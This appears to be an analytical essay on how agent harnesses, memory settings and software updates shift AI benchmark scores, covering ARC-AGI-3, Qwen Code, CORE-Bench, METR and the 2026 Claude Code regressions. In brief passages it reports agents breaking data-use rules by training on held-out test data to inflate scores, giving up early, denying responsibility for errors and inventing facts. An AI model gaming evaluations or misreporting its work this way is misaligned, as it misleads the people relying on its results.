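With the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. At the same ratio, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games with the two settings on, still behind Opus 5. But there is no good reason to assume the ratio would hold. ARC Prize's April paper describes the public games as intentionally easier than the semi-private ones, while its testing policy now describes them as harder.

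Opus 5 might also do much better with a different harness. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, lists a score of 95.5% for Opus 5 on the public games with an open harness called Prime Agent. That score is self-reported, and Prime Agent changes more than two memory settings, so the result isn't a fair comparison with Sol either.

### ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra

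ARC Prize published its own comparison, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on 3 September. The comparison used the semi-private games, which OpenAI could not have studied in advance in the same way as the public ones, and reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the provider designed for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

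| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

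Astra's best scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different levels of reasoning effort. Changing the effort moves the Standard score by up to 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only about three. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

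Effort probably matters more on the Standard harness because the model must rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes at every move, and more reasoning helps it do that. This doesn't explain why Astra scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may have contributed.

The Provider Adapter scores also have almost no room to vary. At maximum effort, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. An agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline would earn a level score of 4 under the squared formula, but level scores are capped at 1.15. Astra could therefore have played much worse and still scored close to 100%. Because the games were so easy for Astra with this harness, the scores can't show whether effort makes a difference. It might matter again on harder games.

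The increase in the bottom row, from 35.2% to 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, is also surprising because retaining reasoning should have no effect if "none" means that the model does no private reasoning. Compaction may account for most of the gain, or the model may still produce some hidden reasoning. Testing retained reasoning and compaction separately would help to answer this, but ARC Prize, like OpenAI, reports results only for the two together.

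The Provider Adapter's higher-scoring runs were also cheaper. In the games that both harnesses solved at the same level of effort, it used 49% fewer tokens, and its runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall. Every run in the table still cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a semi-private run, so few outsiders could afford to repeat the comparison even if they had access to the games.

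### Whether the official harness changed between July and September

Astra's Standard score can be compared with the July scores only if the Standard harness is the official harness that OpenAI criticised. The evidence suggests that it is, at least in its main design. ARC Prize already used the name "standard ARC-AGI-3 harness" for its tests of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The April instructions told models that their replies would carry over, which fits the September description of notes that a model chooses to keep. Constantin also reports GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as a Standard harness score.

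ARC Prize's September description doesn't mention the 175,000-character limit or what happens to old messages. Its *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains how the harness reads a model's replies and retries invalid ones, but doesn't mention the limit or old messages either. ARC Prize could have changed the limit over the summer and kept the name. A developer could check by comparing the versions of the public testing code used in the two months.

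On the same harness, the two OpenAI models scored 7.8% and 62.7%, a very large improvement. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 7.8% against 99.9%. Constantin notes that her own publication, The Next Web, also printed it. Switching to the other harness accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

### How far the result applies to ordinary updates

The two experiments show that platform features can change a score greatly while the model stays the same, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical update. ARC-AGI-3 is unusually sensitive to memory because an agent has to discover the rules and use them over hundreds of moves, and the squared scoring magnifies the penalty for wasted actions. An agent would never fill its context on a five-step task, so compaction would make no difference.

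The experiments also compared having these features with not having them, a bigger change than most updates make. ChatGPT and Codex already used both features in July, so OpenAI's higher score did not mean that its users' agents had improved. The size of the gap is more relevant to a platform that adds retained reasoning for the first time, or loses it through a fault, as Claude Code did in spring 2026. Comparisons on coding tasks are a better guide to how changing the harness affects everyday work.

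### Which score to publish

ARC Prize designed its official test to measure a model's general intelligence, without rewarding people for building software around the model to suit particular games. Its April paper supports this choice with results from one such harness, built at Duke University. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without the harness and 97.1% with it, but scored 0.0% on another game with or without it. According to the paper, the researchers had built the harness for three other games and had no access to these two. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, but this one helped on one of the two.

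The argument is also weaker against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every user of a provider's API.

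OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models with the settings its own products use, because it trains the models to work that way and its customers use them that way. It says public benchmarks had scored its models badly before because the harness discarded their reasoning. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives, and ARC Prize's test of Astra later found an even larger effect.

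Using the same harness for every model can still disadvantage some more than others. A model trained to plan in private loses more when the harness discards its reasoning than one that writes its plans into its replies. Astra seems to have done well on the Standard harness partly because it takes good notes. It invented a compact notation for the state of each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and ARC Prize found its notes more precise than those of other models. The Standard score therefore partly measures note-taking, which may matter little to someone whose agent retains its reasoning.

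The common harness may still have favored Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, part of Opus 5's lead in July could have come from the difference in interfaces.

How a harness displays the game can also favour some models. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as a grid of numbers, and it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When Banwait gave it a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24. This was a single trial on one level, so it is weak evidence of the average effect. But human players see a picture, so a harness that sends only numbers gives the model a different task from the one people play.

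Production settings make models harder to compare. If every provider chooses its own, a difference between two models' scores may come from the memory features rather than the models, and a reader can't tell which. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but considered it acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. Reporting the cost matters because a provider could otherwise raise its score with features that make each run much more expensive. With Astra, the provider's features happened to make the runs cheaper.

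In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both Standard and Provider Adapter scores on its leaderboard, labeled by harness. This is better than publishing only one, because the Standard score is more useful to someone comparing models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter score is more useful to someone who will use OpenAI's memory features. A developer who calls the same model through OpenAI's older interface, without those features, may get an agent closer to the one tested in the Standard setting.

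Like the label on requests to OpenAI's Agents API, the Provider Adapter label doesn't show which version of the provider's software was running. The April paper predicted that the best general ideas from independent harnesses would move into the providers' own systems. As they do, more of the agent will run where ARC Prize can't inspect it.

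## Coding agents tested with the model held fixed

Outsiders can't install an earlier version of a hosted agent's harness to check whether an update made the agent worse, but they can do this with an open-source coding agent because its old releases stay available for download. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same model every time. Later releases used far more tokens, but there was no clear sign that they solved more tasks.

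Qwen Code runs on the user's computer, as Claude Code does, and can update itself without the user's approval. The researchers also counted the releases that five such projects had published by February 2026, and compared the counts with those for two ordinary programming tools, the VS Code editor and GitHub's command-line tool.

| Project | Releases | Days | Releases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
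| OpenCode | 716 | 278 | 18.0 |
| Codex | 518 | 293 | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 330 | 224 | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | 288 | 201 | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | 19 | 90 | 1.5 |
| VS Code | 40 | 352 | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI | 33 | 362 | 0.6 |

Codex averaged nearly two releases a day, but the release counts seem to include previews and nightly builds, which most users never install. Of Qwen Code's 288 releases, only about 44 were stable versions, or one every four or five days. Even at that rate, an evaluator who took a month to test one version and publish the results would be about six stable versions behind.

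### Thirty-five releases with one model

The researchers drew 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified: 20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard, roughly the mix in the full benchmark. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server, so no provider could change it partway through. Each release attempted each task twice, making 3,500 attempts, each limited to ten minutes.

Releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with a range of 23.0% to 39.0%. The best release, v0.0.14, was one of the earliest. The rank correlation between a release's position in the series and its success rate was 0.208, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before and 0 would mean no trend. If there were no trend, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about 23% of the time.

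This is not strong evidence that the harness failed to improve. The experiment could easily have missed a steady rise of three points over the whole series. Qwen Code's developers may also have designed later releases for newer models, so users who updated both the harness and the model could have seen gains that don't appear in a test with one old model. The ten-minute limit could also have hidden gains, because later releases took more steps and so were more likely to run out of time.

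### How much of the range was chance

A gap of 16 points between the best and worst release looks large, but 35 identical releases would also have produced a spread of scores. Suppose each release had faced its own random set of 50 tasks. At a success rate of 30.5%, the standard error of one run would be

√(0.305 × 0.695 ÷ 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 35 random draws are typically about 4.2 standard errors apart, so chance alone would produce a range of about 27 points. A second run on the same tasks would reduce this only slightly. On this calculation, the 16-point range needs no explanation.

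But every release faced the same 50 tasks, so none had the luck of an easier set. The only chance variation left is between repeated attempts at the same task. Two attempts with the same release had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. For a task that the agent solves with probability p, two attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single attempt. The standard error of a release's average over 100 attempts is therefore

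√(0.123 ÷ 2 ÷ 100) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. Thirty-five identical releases would then typically span about 10 points, and a span of 16 would come up less than once in a hundred such experiments. At least some of the releases probably did differ.

Server speed, rather than the harness, may explain the difference. If the server was slower on some days, agents would have hit the time limit more often, which could have lowered the scores of both runs of a release. Retesting an early release at the end would have helped to rule this out, but the 3,500 attempts include no such repeat.

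The experiment is much worse at identifying which updates mattered, because the difference in success rate between two successive releases has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe the step from v0.5.0 to v0.5.1, when the success rate rose from 27% to 34%, as the largest improvement from a single release, and suggest that a five-line change to the default sampling settings may have contributed. But across 34 steps, chance alone would produce one or two changes of that size.

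The published figures for v0.5.0 also conflict. Another passage gives its success rate as 32.5%, down from 39.4% for the previous release. A release tested with 100 attempts can only have a whole-number percentage as its success rate, and 39.4% is above the stated maximum. The figures for individual releases therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

The researchers also tested whether 22 characteristics of the releases correlated with how many tasks they solved. Releases with a larger share of new-feature code tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.438, but adjusting the p-value of 0.0075 for 22 tests raises it to about 0.055. The ratio of bug reports to feature requests had the strongest correlation with success, though it is hard to see how bug reports could make an agent better at repairing software.

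### More tokens for similar results

Average token use per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The text that the harness sends at the start of a task, mostly instructions and tool descriptions, grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. Because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, 18% more turns could raise total token use by about 39% (1.18² ≈ 1.39). Something else, perhaps longer tool output, must account for much of the rest.

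Some of the increase came in sudden steps. Version 0.1.5, released one day after 0.1.4, rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. The success rate stayed at 26.0%, while average token use rose from about 217,000 to 330,000. The paper's discussion gives a much larger increase for the same update, so the figure is uncertain. Qwen Code had more than 300 automated tests, and the update passed all the checks. The tests covered whether the software worked, but not how many benchmark tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used.

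Differences between harnesses can be far larger than differences between releases of one harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, changing the harness moved the success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap had an uncertainty interval that excluded zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

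The harnesses also tended to fail in different ways with both models. Agents in OpenCode got stuck in turns where they took no action, or ran out of time. Agents in OpenHands more often failed to check their work properly or reached the limit on turns. Vats and Golev point out that idle turns use up tokens and also make the user wait.

A 40-fold difference in tokens can produce a smaller or larger difference in price, because providers often charge less for text cached from an earlier request. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) calculates a list price of $0.08 for a job run through an agent called pi and $1.86 for the same job on the same model through Claude Code, mainly because more of pi's input came from the cache. An update that reduced how much of the prompt the provider could reuse might therefore raise the price of a task without changing its result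 or token count.

### Claude Code on two benchmarks

In December 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents independently, reported a much larger effect in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce particular results. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the team's own harness, CORE-Agent. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, they tested it there and it scored 78%.

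| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | about −9 |

The benchmark had 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5 solved about 16 more of them in Claude Code. That difference is more than three times the standard error and hard to attribute to chance. The other three changes were four to eight tasks each, and chance could explain any one of them.

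Carlini also found mistakes in the marking. After checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, the team marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which depended on data from a web address that no longer worked. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%. Changing the harness had added 36 points, and changing the tasks and marking added another 17. CORE-Agent's original 42% came from the old marking and might also have risen with the corrections, so the full gap between 42% and 95% should not be attributed to Claude Code.

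Most of these mistakes went unnoticed when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. They became apparent when a stronger agent solved tasks in valid ways that the marking didn't allow for. A benchmark's marking can therefore become less accurate as agents improve, even if nobody changes it.

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, got a very different result with the same model and Claude Code. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. People had often asked METR whether models would score higher in the products that programmers use.

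In February 2026 METR reported a comparison of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before carrying out the best one. METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizons for each. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, close to an even split. Codex had the longer one in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

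To check whether Claude Code had simply needed more tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. METR had to adapt both products for its tests, and its researcher thought that further prompting, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve their results moderately. Early measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Each product was therefore compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for its model.

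### Why the results differ

METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex gained nothing because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work, and its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by reporting to a nonexistent user, sometimes offering to do more. This may well have hurt its results. But the agents on CORE-Bench also had to finish without help, so the absence of a user can't explain why Claude Code made such a difference there.

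The other harness in the comparison is a more likely explanation. The CORE-Bench team guessed that its own result may have come about because Anthropic trained its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had worked well for weaker models, hindered a stronger one.

METR's result fits better with CORE-Agent limiting Opus 4.5's performance. If training for Claude Code were the main reason for the gain, the model should also have done better in Claude Code on METR's tasks. ReAct's instructions are much simpler than Claude Code's, so they were less likely to interfere with the model's work. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in a simple loop would test this explanation. If it scored close to 78%, most of the gain would have come from leaving CORE-Agent rather than from anything specific to Claude Code.

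A simple loop is not always a strong baseline. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 did better in the two harnesses with a separate planning stage than in ReAct, and the best harness beat the worst by 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was about 6 points.

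Starace's 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 excludes the many attempts in the two planning harnesses that a software fault interrupted. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them could exaggerate the gap if the fault occurred mostly on difficult questions. ReAct also used a different web tool, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 is little evidence of a real effect, because the best and worst of three equally good harnesses will nearly always differ by a few points by chance.

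The harness should also matter more when a task strains the model's context. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Lewis (2026) that changed only how the harness managed context under a tight limit, with the same model and the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent solved 43 tasks (25%) before the change and 72 (43%) after it. Memory features had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3.

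Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks would have been enough to reveal a 36-point gap like the one on CORE-Bench, but too few to rule out a 5-point gap. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how unreliable a small comparison can be by running each of six agent-model combinations 52 times on one task. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

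Identical runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. When the researchers compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, so a company that tests two coding agents this way on a similar job could easily buy the worse one.

Picking the agent with the highest single score would have been even worse. In 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent's program broke the rules about which data it could use, for instance by training on the file meant for checking its predictions.

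### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much model rankings depend on the harness. Its main data are about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. It measures reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked, so a reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking contains no noise.

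When the researchers ranked fixed combinations of a model and a harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. When they ranked the models alone, reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841. A leaderboard that ranks complete agents reliably can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is better.

Their formula for ranking models on one benchmark is

reliability = V_model ÷ (V_model + V_fit/h + V_task/n + V_rest/(n × h))

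where h is the number of harnesses and n the number of tasks. V_model is the variance from lasting differences between models, and V_fit is the variance from how well particular models suit particular harnesses. V_task comes from models being better at some tasks than others, and V_rest is what remains.

Adding tasks shrinks the last two terms but leaves V_fit/h unchanged. If V_fit is as large as V_model, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks are added, but it could reach 0.8 with four. In the real data, unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

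The researchers also estimated how similar the model rankings would be under two different harnesses. Estimated agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

CORE-Bench's place at the top is surprising because four of the six pairs of Claude models in the table above changed order between CORE-Agent and Claude Code. Opus 4.1 was first in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. The estimate of 0.852 covers 34 models, many of which probably differ so much in ability that changing the harness would not reverse their order. A high estimate for the whole leaderboard is therefore little help in choosing between the models near the top. The estimate also uses only 56 of the 102 possible combinations of model and harness.

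Changing the harness can also matter when the total score stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the choice of harness affects which tasks an agent solves more than the choice of model does. After an update, an agent could still score 60% but solve some new tasks and fail some it used to solve, which would make it worse for a customer who relied on the tasks it now fails. The flat success rate across Qwen Code's releases could hide such changes.

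Evaluators who want to rank models can reduce the problem by testing each model in several harnesses. Testing on more kinds of task also helps because it averages out a model's advantages on any one benchmark. The researchers project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also found that absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters to anyone who uses a score to decide whether an agent is below a safety threshold.

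### When a newer model scores lower

A harness that suited one model can be a poor match for its successor. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with Opus 4.6.

| Agent | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0% | 71.2% | −6.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% | 75.6% | −1.2 |
| AgentSPEX | 77.2% | 77.0% | −0.2 |

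Only Live-SWE-agent's 6.8-point fall is large enough to take seriously. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on the same benchmark and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. Live-SWE-agent's fall is slightly outside that range, and the changes for the other two agents are well within it.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSPEX, so they have an interest in showing that its rivals work poorly with new models. Their main results average the two models' scores, which puts AgentSPEX first with 77.1% and Live-SWE-agent last with 74.6%, although Live-SWE-agent was first with Opus 4.5 alone. They suggest that agents are more fragile when prompts and control logic are mixed in the code. However, they don't identify what went wrong in Live-SWE-agent's failed tasks, so a small incompatibility that its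 developers could fix quickly is as plausible as a deep design flaw.

In the flight-delay experiment, the effect of a model upgrade also depended on the harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three agents from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3. The average score rose by 0.0091, less than the typical variation between identical runs. The agent pi gained 0.0152, more than twice as much as either of the others. But when the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from a later year, pi's advantage over the other two was no longer clear.

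This matters for platforms that change the model while customers keep their own instructions and tools, as Google did in July 2026 for developers who had not chosen a model. The provider can check that the new model does better in its own tests, but not that it suits every customer's setup. Prompts that compensated for a weakness in the old model may hinder the new one.

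## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes that users noticed first

An update can make an agent worse even if the provider's tests find nothing wrong. In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that the agent had become forgetful and careless. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. Anthropic had made the earliest change seven weeks before, and by that day it had reversed or fixed all three.

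The changes also affected Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent, and the Claude Agent SDK, which lets developers build their own agents on Claude Code's harness. According to Anthropic, the changes did not affect its API, so developers who called the same models through other software should have noticed no difference.

### What Anthropic changed

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to "high". For some users, the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to "medium" for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to shorten the wait and help users stay within their usage limits. It announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored "high" on 7 April and said that lowering the default had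 been the wrong tradeoff.

On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to remove old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It wanted to make resuming these sessions cheaper. Its servers cache a processed copy of each conversation but delete it after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns later has to wait, and pay, for the servers to process the whole conversation again. Because of a bug, Claude Code went on removing old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

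A bug in Claude Code affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. If a programmer asked the agent why a program crashed, then left for 70 minutes after it had ruled out two explanations, each request after the break kept only the latest block of reasoning. The agent could still see the commands it had run, but it gradually lost its reasons for running them and might test a rejected explanation again. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

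The last change came with Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. The model writes more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. The line also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Combined with other edits to the instructions, it made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

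### Four agents under one name

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort, Opus 4.6 | Clearing bug | Length limits | Test on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | High | No | No | 1 March |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No | |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No | 30 March |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No | 8 April |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No | |
| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes | 18 April |
| From 20 April | High | No | No | |

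At least one of the changes was active on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 19 April. An evaluator who tested Claude Code on 1 March, 30 March, 8 April and 18 April would have tested four different agents, even with Opus 4.6 selected every time.

The four scores might not differ. The clearing bug appeared only after an hour's break, and most benchmarks start each task in a new session and let the agent work without stopping. On such a benchmark, the agent of 8 April would have behaved like the agent of 1 March. An evaluator who also explicitly set the effort to "high" would have seen no effect from any of the changes until 16 April. These choices would have made the results more consistent, but less like what most users were getting.

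The dates are also approximate for any one user. The fix for the clearing bug came with version 2.1.101, so people who had not updated still had the bug. Someone on the slower "stable" channel may have received the bug around 2 April and the fix around 17 April. Anthropic's own dates also differ slightly. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, dated the effort change to 3 March.

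Anthropic made other changes in the same weeks. Brunelle, in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*, describes a late March release that hid an option to clear the agent's context before it carries out a plan. He found that the agent did worse with a fuller context, and he stopped work until he could restore the option. Anthropic later made the option visible by default again. The table lists only the changes that Anthropic blamed, so it may omit others that mattered.

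### What Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's tests of lower effort showed slightly worse performance and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged which of these mattered more to its users. More testing of the same kind would not have prevented that mistake.

The clearing bug got past human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal-only experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested public builds. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

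Some users normally work in resumed sessions, although Anthropic describes these as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, writes that he had 11 Claude Code sessions open that day, often leaves one for an hour or longer, and probably spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. He would have learned very little about the agent he was using from a test suite of short, uninterrupted tasks.

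After finding the bug, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. With access to all the relevant code, the tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the tool would have prevented the release, because Anthropic already knew the code contained a bug and doesn't say how many false warnings the tool gives on sound code.

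The length limits passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed individual lines of the instructions and tested the effect with a wider range of evaluations. In one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each showed a drop of 3%.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one fault. The company's public replies changed over time. By the time Fortune (2026) reported on the complaints in mid-April, a spokesperson had already said that the effort change was listed in the changelog. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the early replies. Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency.

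### An audit of 6,852 sessions

VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April. It contained an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. A programmer with the username benvanik posted the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) and explained that Claude had produced it from his own data. The sessions therefore appear to come from one very heavy user rather than Laurenzo's whole team.

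| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These are counts of recorded actions and don't depend on anyone's memory or mood, so they are good evidence that the agent came to behave very differently for this user. It read much less code before making changes, and he interrupted it more often.

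These figures are poor evidence about what caused the decline. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, so most of the decline happened more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The analysis also ends before the length limits were introduced and covers only a week of the clearing bug.

bcherny suggested an earlier cause in his reply. With Opus 4.6, he wrote, Claude Code had switched on 9 February to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason at each turn. If that date is right, most of the "good" period came before the new model, and the audit partly compares two models. In a later comment, bcherny described another user's sessions, which had run at high effort throughout. The turns in which the agent had invented facts contained no reasoning at all, and he suspected adaptive thinking. He suggested turning it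 off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another that the results were still poor. Anthropic's April report doesn't mention the problem, so its three changes may not explain all the complaints.

The user's work changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. The number of edits rose from about 1,200 in the first period to about 15,000 in the third. Some of the new projects may have needed fewer reads per edit, and an agent with less supervision may well need more interruptions. No one gave the agent the same task in both months, which would have shown whether the agent had become worse or only the work had changed.

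The most widely repeated finding is one of the weakest. The user had written a script that stopped the agent from giving up early or denying responsibility for an error. It triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it probably wasn't running earlier, and it's unclear from the audit whether anyone searched the older sessions for the phrases that triggered it.

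The audit also estimated that the typical length of the model's reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February. Claude Code stopped storing the reasoning in readable form in March, so estimates for later dates rely on the length of an encoded field, which had closely tracked the length of the reasoning. bcherny replied that hiding the reasoning did not reduce it, and that the missing text might have misled Claude when it wrote the analysis. But he accepted that adaptive thinking and lower effort would have affected how much the model reasoned.

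Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems had specific technical causes. Both explanations could be true, because each of the three changes was a plausible way to save computing power as well as time. The audit found that, after 8 March, the model reasoned about 18% less outside US working hours than during them, though the figures for single hours varied a lot. Users who blamed office-hours demand had predicted the opposite.

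Other figures in the press are even weaker evidence of a decline. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, practically the same rate as Opus 4.1 (51%) and Sonnet 4.5 (50%).

### How many trials it takes to find a three-point fall

Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tasks and an update reduces this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, an evaluator needs approximately

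n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

independent trials of each version, where p is the success rate and d is the size of the fall. The 7.84 comes from the two chosen percentages: it is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Here

n = 7.84 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,800

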